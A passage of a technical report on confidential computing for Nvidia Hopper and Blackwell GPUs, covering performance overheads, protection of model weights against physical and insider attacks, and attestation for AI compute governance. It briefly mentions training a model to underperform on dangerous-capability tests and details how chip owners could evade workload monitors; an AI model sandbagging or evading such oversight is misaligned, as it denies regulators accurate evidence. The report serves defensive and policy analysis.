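The pattern also appears within each generation. Zhu and colleagues measured larger losses on the H200 than on the H100 for the same models, although the two GPUs were in different servers. Yin and Wang found that one workload lost about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, even though both cards had almost the same encrypted copy speed.

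The fixed delay explains only part of the gap between the H200 and the B300. The throughput figures for Qwen3.6-27B can be converted into the time each server needs to produce 1,000 tokens:

| GPU, asynchronous scheduling | Mode off | Confidential mode | Added time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 286 ms | 322 ms | 36 ms | 11.2% |
| B300 | 221 ms | 282 ms | 61 ms | 21.5% |

If confidential mode had added 36 ms on the B300, as it did on the H200, the loss would have been 14%. The other 7 or 8 percentage points come from additional delay on the B300, which Yin and Wang attribute to the work of scheduling copies to overlap when they cannot. The slower kernel launches that Verma and Drean measured may also contribute.

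Memory encryption is a less likely cause. Chrapek and colleagues expected it to slow Blackwell, but the B300 does not encrypt its memory.

Choosing synchronous scheduling at start-up removes most of the difference in overhead between the two GPUs. With this option, the B300 in confidential mode loses 9.2% compared with its best result with confidential mode off, and the H200 loses 10.4%. The B300 is 29% faster than the H200 with confidential mode off. In confidential mode, it is only 14% faster with the default setting, but 31% faster when both use synchronous scheduling.

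### When GPUs have to communicate

For work spread across several GPUs, Hopper has a small advantage if the tenant doesn't need encrypted NVLink. Verma and Drean found that large transfers between H200s kept 94% of their normal bandwidth, compared with 89% on the B300s. Each small exchange took an extra 9–13 µs on Hopper and 10–15 µs on Blackwell. Hopper can also keep using multicast because its switches are inside the trusted boundary.

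If the tenant does not trust the links, Hopper has no fast way to protect traffic between GPUs. The tenant could put each GPU in its own CVM and send encrypted traffic through the CPUs and the network, but Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB/s for this, compared with 40 GB/s without confidential computing. The software encryption that Lee and colleagues emulated kept NVLink but multiplied the training time. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s over encrypted NVLink, about 170 times the limit for Hopper's route through the CPUs.

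Training results are harder to compare because Verma and Drean trained Gemma 4 31B on the H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on the B300s. Hopper lost less performance when they updated all the weights, and Blackwell lost less with LoRA. The differences are 3 percentage points or less, and the different models could easily account for them.

### Results by workload

The table gives throughput lost unless it states otherwise.

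| Workload | Hopper | Blackwell | Like for like? | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on one GPU | Close to none (H200) | 0.2% (B300) | Yes | Yin and Wang |
| CPU-to-GPU copy, one CUDA context | 82% (H200) | 80% (B300) | Yes | Yin and Wang |
| Launching a kernel | About 2.0 times as long (H200) | 3.5 times as long (B300) | Yes | Verma and Drean |
| Serving Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM default | 11.2% (H200) | 21.5% (B300) | Nearly; vLLM versions may differ | Yin and Wang |
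| The same with synchronous scheduling, against the best ordinary result | 10.4% (H200) | 9.2% (B300) | Nearly; vLLM versions may differ | Yin and Wang |
| Large transfers over NVLink | 6%, plaintext (H200) | 11%, encrypted (B300) | Same test, different protection | Verma and Drean |
| Training all weights, eight GPUs | 18.0% (H200) | 21.0% (B300) | No; different models | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA training, eight GPUs | 32.3% (H200) | 29.7% (B300) | No; different models | Verma and Drean |
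| Serving a model of 7–9 billion parameters, standard software | 3–16% (H100, H200) | 33–39% (B200) | No; different models, software and loads | Zhu and colleagues, Chrapek and colleagues and Wang and colleagues for Hopper; Asad and Grunseid for Blackwell |
| Training with encryption between GPUs | 88% on average, emulated, four GPUs | 10–13%, eight B200s | No; emulation against real hardware | Lee and colleagues; Asad and Grunseid |
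| Switching between models | 31–41% (H100) | No test with the mode off | No | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

Nvidia claims "nearly identical" throughput in a technical brief that, as Verma and Drean point out, publishes no measurements. The claim is accurate for arithmetic on both generations and fair for inference on a well-tuned Blackwell server. It does not hold for standard serving software on Blackwell, which lost 11–39% in most tests, or for training, which lost 10–30%.

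The claim could also mislead a company moving from Hopper, because a server that lost 11% on an H200 may lose twice that on a B300 if nobody changes the settings. A provider that repeats the claim should therefore name the model, the load, and the serving program with its version and scheduling option.

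## Judging whether model weights are protected

Model weights need stronger protection than any single prompt. A stolen prompt exposes one conversation, but stolen weights work on any suitable server, and the company cannot recall them. A thief needs to succeed only once, on any machine that ever loads the model. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning a language model at tens of millions of dollars, so even an expensive attack could pay for itself.

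NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that confidential mode "preserves the confidentiality and integrity of AI models" on Blackwell. This claim holds against only some attackers. A company protecting its weights has to consider a curious administrator with ordinary access, an attacker with full control of the host, an insider on its own staff, a thief with physical access to the server, and a state, which can combine all of these methods and put pressure on suppliers.

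### Storage and key release

The weights are stored encrypted on the provider's disk, so an administrator, a hostile host or a thief who pulls out the drive can copy the file but cannot read it. If the key later leaks, however, copies made earlier become readable, even if the file on the server has since been re-encrypted. The company can limit the damage by using a different key for each provider, so that a leak at one does not expose the files held at another.

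The GPU's session keys exist as soon as the driver loads, although Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases them only after attestation succeeds. The check that protects the weights is therefore the one on the company's key server.

A strict release policy stops the administrator and the host from getting the weights, but not an employee of the company who can edit the policy or read the key.

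### CPU memory and the attacks on it

Once the CVM has the key, it decrypts the weights into main memory, where the CPU's encryption protects them from the host. Researchers have broken this protection in software several times. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on such flaws from 2022 to 2026, eight on SEV-SNP and four on TDX. This is weak evidence that TDX is safer, since researchers have had longer to study AMD's technology. The untrusted owner has to install the fixes, which come as firmware and microcode updates. The company can't force an update, but it can withhold the key from a server whose attestation shows an outdated platform.

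Physical attacks are harder to address with a policy. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that place an interposer between the CPU and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, by a group led from KU Leuven | DDR4 | Physical access and an interposer costing about $50 | Access to memory protected by SGX, Intel's older technology for shielding single programs, and a way around SEV-SNP's attestation |
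| WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | The key that signs an SGX machine's attestation evidence |
| TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | DDR5 | Physical access, control of the host's operating system and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, which let them forge TDX quotes, and signing keys from inside an SEV-SNP machine |

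All three attacks exploit the way server CPUs encrypt memory. To save time and space, the CPUs leave out the non-repeating number that AES-GCM uses on the GPU's links. The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext, and someone with access to the memory bus can learn from the repetitions or put old ciphertext back.

TEE.fail matters most for Blackwell because it targets DDR5 memory, which Intel's supported CPUs and AMD's Genoa and Turin use. Battering RAM applies to AMD's Milan, the oldest CPU on Nvidia's supported list, which uses DDR4. WireTap does not directly affect any TDX server on that list.

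None of these attacks took a key from a GPU. TEE.fail showed that a forged TDX quote also undermines Nvidia's evidence. The attacker runs the CVM without protection, presents the false quote with a relayed report from a genuine GPU, and receives the key to the weights. The attacker therefore doesn't need to pull gigabytes of weights off the memory bus, which would be much harder than recovering one signing key.

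The company's record of CPU platforms gives some protection here. A stolen Intel key identifies only the machine it came from, so an attacker who buys a second-hand server and extracts its key cannot pass that server off as one the company has recorded. The attacker has to tamper with a recorded server, so protecting the weights also depends on guards, locked cages and cameras at the data centre.

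Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their threat models, but Nvidia's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, lists among the goals of confidential computing that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". Nvidia can meet that goal on PCIe, where its own engines do the encryption, but it depends for DDR memory on CPU makers who have not committed to the same goal. A buyer who reads only Nvidia's white paper would overestimate the protection.

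### The crossing to the GPU

A thief who records PCIe traffic gets only ciphertext, and a short calculation shows how little a long-lived session key adds to the risk.

By the usual bound for AES-GCM, the chance of telling the ciphertext from random noise is roughly the square of the number of 16-byte blocks sent under one key, divided by 2^129. A 59 GiB model has about 4 billion blocks, or 2^32, so loading it once gives:

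(2^32)^2 ÷ 2^129 = 2^−65

If the link ran continuously for 90 days at 11.26 GB/s under a single key, an attacker would have only about a one in 20 million chance of telling the ciphertext from noise. Success would not reveal the weights, because decrypting the ciphertext is far harder. On the H100, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, transfers fail once a channel has used up its non-repeating numbers. This stops the application but prevents dangerous reuse of those numbers. Replacing keys is good practice, but the company has more urgent problems.

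### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package, next to the processor. The weights stay there while the model runs. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, an early Blackwell GPU, introduces "HBM memory and NVLINK encryption". Yin and Wang write that a firewall protects the memory, which is not encrypted.

Neither statement is based on a direct test. Chrapek and colleagues give no source for their statement, and they tested only an H100 because no cloud provider then offered the B100 with confidential computing. Yin and Wang had a B300 but support their statement by citing Gu and colleagues, who examined an H100.

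Memory speed alone doesn't show whether GPU memory is encrypted. Yin and Wang argue that the memory runs at nearly full speed because it has no cipher, but Blackwell's NVLink hardware encrypts at close to link speed, so a fast memory cipher is at least conceivable. Their memory test also ran 9% slower in confidential mode, which neither a missing cipher nor a fast one precisely predicts.

*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for making stolen GPU memory harder to interpret, agrees with Yin and Wang. It describes the weights on both Hopper and Blackwell as plaintext behind access control, and argues that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access prohibitively. That argument is too strong, because the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its memory and still works as a data-centre card, although its memory is slower than HBM. *CloakLM* also wrongly describes NVLink as encrypted on Hopper as well as Blackwell,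 so it is unreliable on the differences between the two.

Nvidia's release notes are the best evidence on whether the B200 encrypts its HBM. Nvidia states in the RTX PRO 6000 entry that the card encrypts traffic to its external memory. The B200 entry in the same document has nearly the same wording but omits that statement. If the B200 encrypted its HBM, Nvidia would probably have mentioned it there.

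In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which seems to imply that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. But the sentence also covers Hopper, which does not encrypt its HBM, so the phrase probably refers to data entering and leaving the GPU. Their description of what Blackwell adds for several GPUs mentions NVLink encryption but not memory.

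The company should therefore assume that the B200 and B300 hold its weights as plaintext behind a firewall, unless a clear statement from Nvidia or a published hardware test shows otherwise.

### What plaintext HBM means for a physical attacker

Whether the HBM is encrypted makes no difference against the administrator or the host, because the firewall blocks both. It matters when someone opens the package and probes the wires between the memory and the processor. With plaintext HBM, a successful probe yields the weights directly. If the HBM were encrypted, the probe would record ciphertext, and the attacker would still need the key from inside the chip. The strength of that protection would depend on the cipher, as the CPU attacks worked against encrypted memory.

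Chrapek and colleagues rate the CPU's protection as stricter than the H100's, partly because CPUs encrypt their memory and the H100 does not. But attackers with physical access broke the CPU's encrypted memory first, because it sits in removable modules where an interposer fits. The H100's HBM has no socket, and its connections are buried under several layers of packaging.

The risk of destroying the chip makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. If an attacker had an even chance of reading each package and needed eight different parts of a model spread over eight GPUs, his chance of getting them all in a single attempt on one server would be one in 256. But if he owned the server, he could load the model again on other GPUs and retry the missing parts, so he would need about 16 GPUs on average. At the $30,000 that Chrapek and colleagues give for an H100, those would cost about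 $480,000, plus a laboratory and skilled staff. Fragile packaging therefore deters a thief more than it deters a state. The even chance is only an assumption, and nobody has published such an attack on a Blackwell GPU.

The company can make retries harder by having its key server accept only GPUs it has on record. Each destroyed chip then has to be replaced with one the company approves. If eight GPUs fail within a month, the company should investigate before releasing the key again.

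Nvidia's release notes do not name the cipher that protects the RTX PRO 6000's more exposed memory. A company that chooses this card for valuable weights should ask whether identical data produces identical ciphertext.

### NVLink and shutdown

The weights mostly stay on the GPUs they are loaded onto, so NVLink carries partial results more often than weights. Some loaders do copy weights from one GPU to another, and Blackwell's encryption protects the weights then too. The remaining doubt is that the host controls the NVLink switches, and no signed evidence covers that control.

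The GPU wipes its memory at reset, and Gu and colleagues traced how the driver also erases memory while the CVM is still running. The driver divides a large area into chunks and sends signed commands to SEC2, the GPU's security processor, which fills each chunk with zeros and signals when it has finished. After the last chunk, the GPU also flushes its caches. Earlier drivers signed these commands with a key they also used for other work, but newer ones have a separate key.

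A hostile host might fake one of SEC2's unprotected completion signals and make the driver believe that a chunk of memory was already empty. This should not expose the weights to the host, because the firewall blocks it until the separate wipe at reset. The weights could still leak if the CVM reused that memory for another program, so a company that runs programs it doesn't trust should reset the GPU between them.

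Shutdown does not erase copies outside the GPU. The encrypted file remains on the provider's disk, and any plaintext that the serving program wrote to unencrypted storage also remains.

### Which attacker is stopped at each stage

The table assumes a B200 or B300 with current firmware, a key server run by the company, and a strict release policy.

| Stage | Curious administrator | Compromised host | Insider at the company | Thief at the server | State |
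|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Stopped | Stopped, but can copy or delete the file | Not stopped if they can obtain the key | Stopped | Stopped until it obtains the key |
| Key release | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped if one person can change the policy | May succeed with forged CPU evidence | May succeed with forged evidence or pressure on staff |
| CPU memory | Stopped | Stopped unless TDX or SEV-SNP has an unfixed flaw | Not stopped if they can approve a malicious image | May extract small secrets, including keys | Likely to succeed with enough access |
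| PCIe | Stopped | Stopped, but sees sizes and timing | Same as CPU memory | Stopped | Stopped |
| GPU memory | Stopped | Stopped | Same as CPU memory | Stopped in practice by the packaging | May succeed in a laboratory |
| NVLink | Stopped | Probably stopped; depends on how the GPUs agree on keys | Same as CPU memory | Stopped | Probably stopped |
| Shutdown | Stopped | Stopped | Keeps any copy already made | Stopped | Keeps any copy already made |

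Confidential computing makes the most difference in the first two columns, because on an ordinary server the administrator and the host could read the weights at almost every stage after decryption.

### Flaws in the GPU and its firmware

An attacker can also look for flaws in the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues list studies published from 2022 to 2024 on Nvidia GPUs, covering electromagnetic leaks, weak isolation between slices of a shared GPU, leaks through shared caches, and malicious code injection. They do not present any of these as a break of confidential mode. Most of the studies assume that the attacker and the victim share the GPU, which confidential mode prevents by giving the whole GPU to one CVM. They become relevant again if an attacker takes over the CVM, because the attacker then shares the GPU with the company's model.

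Electromagnetic leaks may be an exception, since an attacker with a receiver near the machine does not need to run a program on the GPU. To copy the weights this way, the attacker would have to recover billions of exact numbers, which is far more information than the type of model or the length of an answer.

Firmware is a more serious concern because an attacker who ran their own firmware on the GPU could switch off the firewall. Secure boot prevents this as long as Nvidia's signing key stays secret and the signed firmware has no exploitable flaw. An old version with a known flaw can still pass attestation, so whenever Nvidia publishes a security bulletin on the driver or the VBIOS, the company should remove the affected versions from its approved list.

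A state might also compel or infiltrate a manufacturer to insert malicious code. If the code arrived in an update, the measurements would differ from the approved ones, and a company that pins exact versions would have time to review the update. If the approved version already contained the code, attestation would pass without detecting it.

An attack on the infrastructure can also change a model instead of stealing it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a demonstration with Nvidia of how a compromise beneath the operating system could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells tools for detecting such compromises. The demonstration is a reason to check the hash of the weights inside the CVM as well as protect them from theft.

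### What the hardware cannot stop

A customer who takes over the CVM through a flaw in the serving program can read the weights without breaking any encryption. Serving programs are large and change often, so most criminals are more likely to use this route than a laboratory attack.

The company can make the theft slower by restricting what leaves the CVM. At four bits per parameter, the MiniMax model in the eight-GPU tests takes up about 115 GB. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit network connection, an attacker could copy it in about 92 seconds. Suppose instead that the CVM can send out only text, at the 5,717 tokens per second that Asad and Grunseid measured with 128 requests, and that each token carries four bytes:

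115 GB ÷ (5,717 × 4 bytes per second) = about 58 days

Even to finish in that time, the attacker would have to take over the server's entire output, which customers would notice. This kind of limit must run where the attacker cannot change it. If it runs inside the CVM, an attacker who fully takes over the CVM can remove it. It is safer on a separate gateway that the company controls. The provider's network can add another limit, but the company cannot rely on it.

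The program can further protect the weights by deleting the file's key from memory once the model has loaded and clearing any copy of the weights that the operating system has cached. The image should have no remote login, even though engineers could use one to fix faults, because a thief with an engineer's password could use it to read the weights.

Theft by authorised staff needs a different remedy. Attestation identifies the software that is running, but it does not show whether an employee had a good reason to approve it. The company should require two people to approve each new image and each change to the release policy, and keep the key in a device that does not give staff a readable copy. The weights also exist outside the rented server, on training machines, in backups and with researchers who test the model. Confidential computing on the serving machine does not protect those copies,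 and an insider would probably steal whichever copy is easiest to reach.

Customers can copy a model without access to its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them. They can sometimes recover part of the weights too. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) reports extracting the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20. That layer is a tiny part of a model, and providers can prevent the attack by returning less detail about the probability of each token. Training on answers is harder to prevent because the attacker uses the service as intended.

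Confidential computing can make it harder to detect someone copying a model by collecting its answers in bulk. If the company promises customers that it cannot read their prompts, it gives up the logs that would show this. It would then have to run the detection inside the CVM and output only a warning or a count. Watermarks in a model's weights or output may help the company prove afterwards that someone copied the model, but Chrapek and colleagues point out that such methods detect theft rather than prevent it.

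### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND define five security levels by the attacker each should be able to stop. They recommend confidential computing as one of several urgent measures, alongside keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces people use to access the model. The report appeared before Blackwell's confidential mode, so the last two columns below apply its levels to the company's server and are not RAND's ratings.

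| Level | Attacker it should stop | What confidential mode contributes | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | More than enough on the host's side | Sound passwords and updates |
| SL2 | A skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Protection if the provider's administrator account is stolen | A well-maintained serving program |
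| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider, with months and up to $1 million | Protection from the provider's insiders, but not the company's own | Approval by two people, few copies and output limits |
| SL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state agency, with up to $10 million | A real obstacle to remote attacks | A guarded site, since physical access defeats the CPU's protection |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | One layer among many | Isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data and purpose-built hardware |

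RAND's attacker budgets fit physical attacks poorly. Its budget for an amateur would cover the TEE.fail equipment, but an amateur would lack the skill and access to the data centre. A provider's technician has the access and may need only the skill. The main question in judging a server is therefore who can get close to it and for how long, rather than how much an attack costs.

A rented server in confidential mode could form part of an SL3 design. A claim to SL4 requires evidence about the building and the people in it, which GPU and CPU attestation cannot provide. A claim that confidential mode alone provides SL5 would contradict RAND, which expected that level to require hardware and facilities that mostly did not exist when it published its report.

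*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out a more detailed design that keeps both the owner's weights and the customer's data encrypted until they reach code that has passed attestation. The company can use RAND's levels to decide how much protection it needs, but this design is more useful for checking where the plaintext appears and which code can read it. In the example, that code is everything in the CVM image, so it is better for the image to contain less code.

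### Reported use for weights

There is little public evidence that AI labs protect their most valuable weights this way. OpenAI's 2024 *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* called on the industry to develop accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach an attested GPU, but it did not describe OpenAI's own servers. Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs is design research and also does not show that Anthropic serves its models this way.

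Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rented out H100s with confidential computing, but availability is little evidence of who uses it or why. The companies that have published the most on Blackwell, including Phala and Tinfoil, mainly advertise the privacy of customers' prompts. Their benchmarks also use models such as Qwen, Gemma and Kimi, whose weights anyone can download. These benchmarks show that a protected server can run a large model with a measured overhead, but they don't test whether anyone can steal secret weights.

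The closest match to the company's situation is Google's plan to run its Gemini models in customers' own data centres. In April 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that the models would run on Blackwell servers with confidential computing, to protect both the customers' prompts and the models. Google has a strong reason to protect the models, because Gemini's weights are not public and the servers are on someone else's premises.

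It is also the hardest case for the technology, because a customer who owns the building has unlimited time with the server, as the 2025 memory attacks require. Google would need to rely on contracts, tamper-evident equipment and its choice of customers as well as on encryption. So would the company in the example if it installed its model at a client's site. Its weights would be safer in a guarded data centre whose owner could lose its business by tampering with the server.

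## Using attestation to verify AI chip use for governance

Attestation helps a company protect its model on somebody else's server. A government could use the same signed evidence to check what the owner of AI chips does with them, for example to enforce a limit on large training runs, keep exported chips out of a forbidden country, or confirm that another state is keeping an agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agreement in which states promise each other not to train models beyond existing capabilities for a time. Each state would want proof that the others were keeping the promise, but none would hand over its weights or training data as proof.

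### The chip's owner as the suspect

Confidential computing protects the tenant from the server's owner. A regulator also distrusts the owner, but the owner may be the tenant too, and so control the building, the host and the software inside the CVM. In that case, the firewall that stops administrators from reading GPU memory also stops the regulator.

The regulator also has less leverage than a tenant. The company in the example can withhold its decryption key from a server that fails a check. A regulator usually holds nothing the owner needs, so the owner can ignore a failed check and keep computing unless a law, a contract or a licence built into the chip imposes a consequence.

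A regulator also has a harder question to answer than the company, which can confirm that one machine is sound from that machine's valid report. The regulator wants to know that the owner did nothing beyond the attested activity, on that machine or any other, and signed evidence of one activity does not rule out another.

Finally, the chip owner whose compliance is being verified has physical access to the hardware. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to monitor large training runs, accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, warns that companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand such an owner.

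Shavit's remedy is to inspect a random sample of chips, because most hardware attacks visibly damage the chip. The 2025 attacks on CPU memory weaken this argument, because an owner could probably remove the interposer before an inspection and keep the stolen signing key. Those attacks did not reach the GPU's keys, so a regulator can trust the GPU's report more than the CPU's quote. However, the CPU's quote is the evidence of what software used the chip.

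### Claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | What Blackwell's evidence shows today | What added software could show | What needs new hardware or people on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has these chips | A signed identity for each GPU that the owner presents | Whether the identities match sales records | Finding chips that the owner has not presented |
| The chips are in this place | Nothing | A maximum distance from a known server, based on the delay of a signed reply | Reliable results if the owner can extract keys from the chip |
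| This code ran | The GPU's firmware and driver and, with the CPU's quote, the CVM's image at start-up | A continuous log of the programs and models that the image loads | Coverage of time outside confidential mode, and protection against forged CPU quotes |
| The run was inference, not training | Nothing direct | That an approved image, which can only serve a model, was running | An independent measurement, such as the current the GPU draws |
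| The run used this much compute | Nothing direct; the number of GPUs sets a ceiling | Counts of tokens or training steps from an approved image | A counter that the owner cannot reset or bypass |
| This model passed this test | The image that ran the test, if the CPU measured it | A signed statement linking the model, the test and the result | Assurance that the owner does not use a different model elsewhere |

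The ceiling in the fifth row is high. Shavit puts an H100 at 10^15 operations per second, so 1,000 of them running perfectly for a year could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly 100 times his figure for training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and B200s are faster than H100s. Counting the chips therefore rules out only the very largest training runs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, cites a judgement that detailed workload verification through TEEs is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although confidential computing is getting closer to it. The main limitation listed in the survey is the lack of multi-GPU support. This no longer applies to Blackwell, which supports eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips across many servers. To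 verify such a run, a regulator would have to combine evidence from every server and show that no others had joined.

The network between the chips could supply part of the evidence needed to verify how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests hardware that verifies how a cluster is connected and, if the law allows, limits how many accelerators can work together. Nvidia's switches for GB200 racks can already sign measurements of their firmware, according to the company's *Switch System Attestation View*. Those measurements identify the software that started on a switch, but not which GPUs later exchanged data through it.

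### Proving that a model passed a test

The last claim in the table is the closest to being verifiable today. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the model's provider.

1. A TEE starts from a published image. The provider and the auditor each check its evidence, as the company's key server does, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test code and questions.
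2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the image.
3. The TEE signs a statement containing hashes of the model, test code, questions and result, and publishes it in a public log.
4. When the provider later serves the model from a TEE, that TEE checks the model's hash against the log. Each answer comes with evidence that links it to the tested model and its score.

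The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU at the time. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compressed to four bits per parameter to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9%.

The reported cost is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU instance. At the reported prices, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, so the enclave cost 48 times as much. The projected overhead with a confidential GPU is as low as five times. The Blackwell measurements suggest it would be much smaller, since even unmodified vLLM on eight B300s only about doubled the time per token.

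The drop in accuracy is a more serious problem for a regulator. The protocol lets a provider show that the tested model is a compressed version of the one it deploys, but the two can behave differently, so a safety test might find a fault in one that the other lacks. With eight B200s in one CVM, a provider could avoid this problem for many models by testing them at full size.

A signed result is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. Developers could train a model to underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the evidence would accurately record the low score. Petrie and colleagues think hardware could help verify that no such training took place, but they say this is very difficult to do while preserving privacy.

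Commercial services do not yet provide this evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered Nvidia's confidential computing through its public interface. It estimates that within two to three years, vendors could adapt existing systems to comply with a rule requiring attested inference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on confidential inference, but describes the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial. It also notes that most work on confidential computing concerns inference rather than training.

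### Telling training from inference

Shavit's design relies on the fact that training changes a model's weights. At random moments, the firmware would pause the work, copy the part of the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and keep a hash of the copy. The owner would also save a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector who found a hash on a chip would ask for the matching transcript, then check that retraining from it would produce those weights.

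Inference is easier to check, because the weights in memory should match a declared model and stay the same. However, Blackwell's firmware does not take snapshots of the weights. Nvidia would have to write and sign firmware that does, and the chips' owner would have to install it. Shavit also points out that the same chips run work such as climate modelling, and that there is no straightforward way to tell such work from training. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt, and an owner could hide a training run on those.

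*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a lower-overhead approach for fine-tuning and inference. The owner runs the main work at full speed on ordinary hardware and records cryptographic commitments, which fix the intermediate results without revealing them. Later, a TEE recomputes a sample of the work and compares the results. This can show whether the owner did the declared work properly, but not whether they also trained a second model on another GPU.

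A measurement from outside the chip could cover that gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current probe on the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of inference, training and idle time. A model fitted only to recordings of the permitted work then checked each five-second window for differences. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

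Kimpson contrasts this with two other 2026 studies that trained classifiers on labelled examples of AI training. They reached accuracies of 97% and 98%, but in one of them detection fell to 43% for a disguise the classifier had not seen. A regulator using a model of permitted work does not need to anticipate the disguises a chip owner might invent.

The recording of permitted work is the weak point, because the regulator has to make it on the owner's hardware. Kimpson's alarm threshold was based on 340 windows of permitted work, or about 28 minutes. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the recording, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra false alarms. Running a known training job as a check did not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training.

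Attestation might help here. If the regulator makes the recording while an approved image is running in confidential mode, the CPU's quote is evidence that no hidden training program was running alongside it. Combining the recording with attestation is untested, and a forged quote would defeat it. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and ran on a single GPU, so the results may not carry over to a large model spread across eight B200s. He also did not test the detector against an owner who adapts to it.

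### Proposals for licences and new hardware

CNAS describes two uses for security features on a chip. In verification, the user proves a claim, such as the amount of computation in a training run. With an operating licence, the chip works only while it holds a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. An owner who refused a check would eventually lose the use of the chip, so a licence would give the regulator leverage it otherwise lacks.

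*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a basic licence that Nvidia or another chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. It estimates that chips with certain common security features could support this within a year. CNAS estimates that hardware able to resist tampering by a determined owner would take 18 months to four years. In the meantime, it suggests making tampering leave visible marks, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

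The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues would enclose each AI chip, or a group of chips, with a separate guarantee processor that can monitor everything going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its claims, and could also permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor could combine claims from many chips, so a state could prove that a model used less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a chip that had not installed a firmware update for three months.

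*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers less demanding versions of these guarantees, from software and firmware changes to hardware added to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting with protocols that use the attestation features of current GPUs and CPUs, with counting training operations as an early target. Blackwell is a useful test platform for this work, even though it does not meet their standard of physical security.

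That standard is hard to meet because the enclosure would have to withstand a state that owns the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect it to take several years to develop. Even then, a state that makes its own chips could leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones. Petrie and colleagues argue that a state would still have little to gain from cheating if the others could detect it quickly. In their simple model, an agreement holds if a cheater's chance of winning the race is at most 75%, the participants see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and they do not value winning far above the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show that the speed of detection matters, which favours continuous monitoring over an annual visit.

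Hardware that enforces rules also gives power to whoever writes them. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several major states to approve each rule, and argue that devices limited to verification would give governments no new means of coercion. The second argument is less reassuring within one country, where a regulator could make operating a data centre conditional on attestation reports.

### Checking where chips are

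CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that export controls on AI chips are hard to target well. US lawmakers currently care most about verifying where chips are. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia was developing an optional feature that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature relies on the GPU's confidential-computing functions and was due on Blackwell first.

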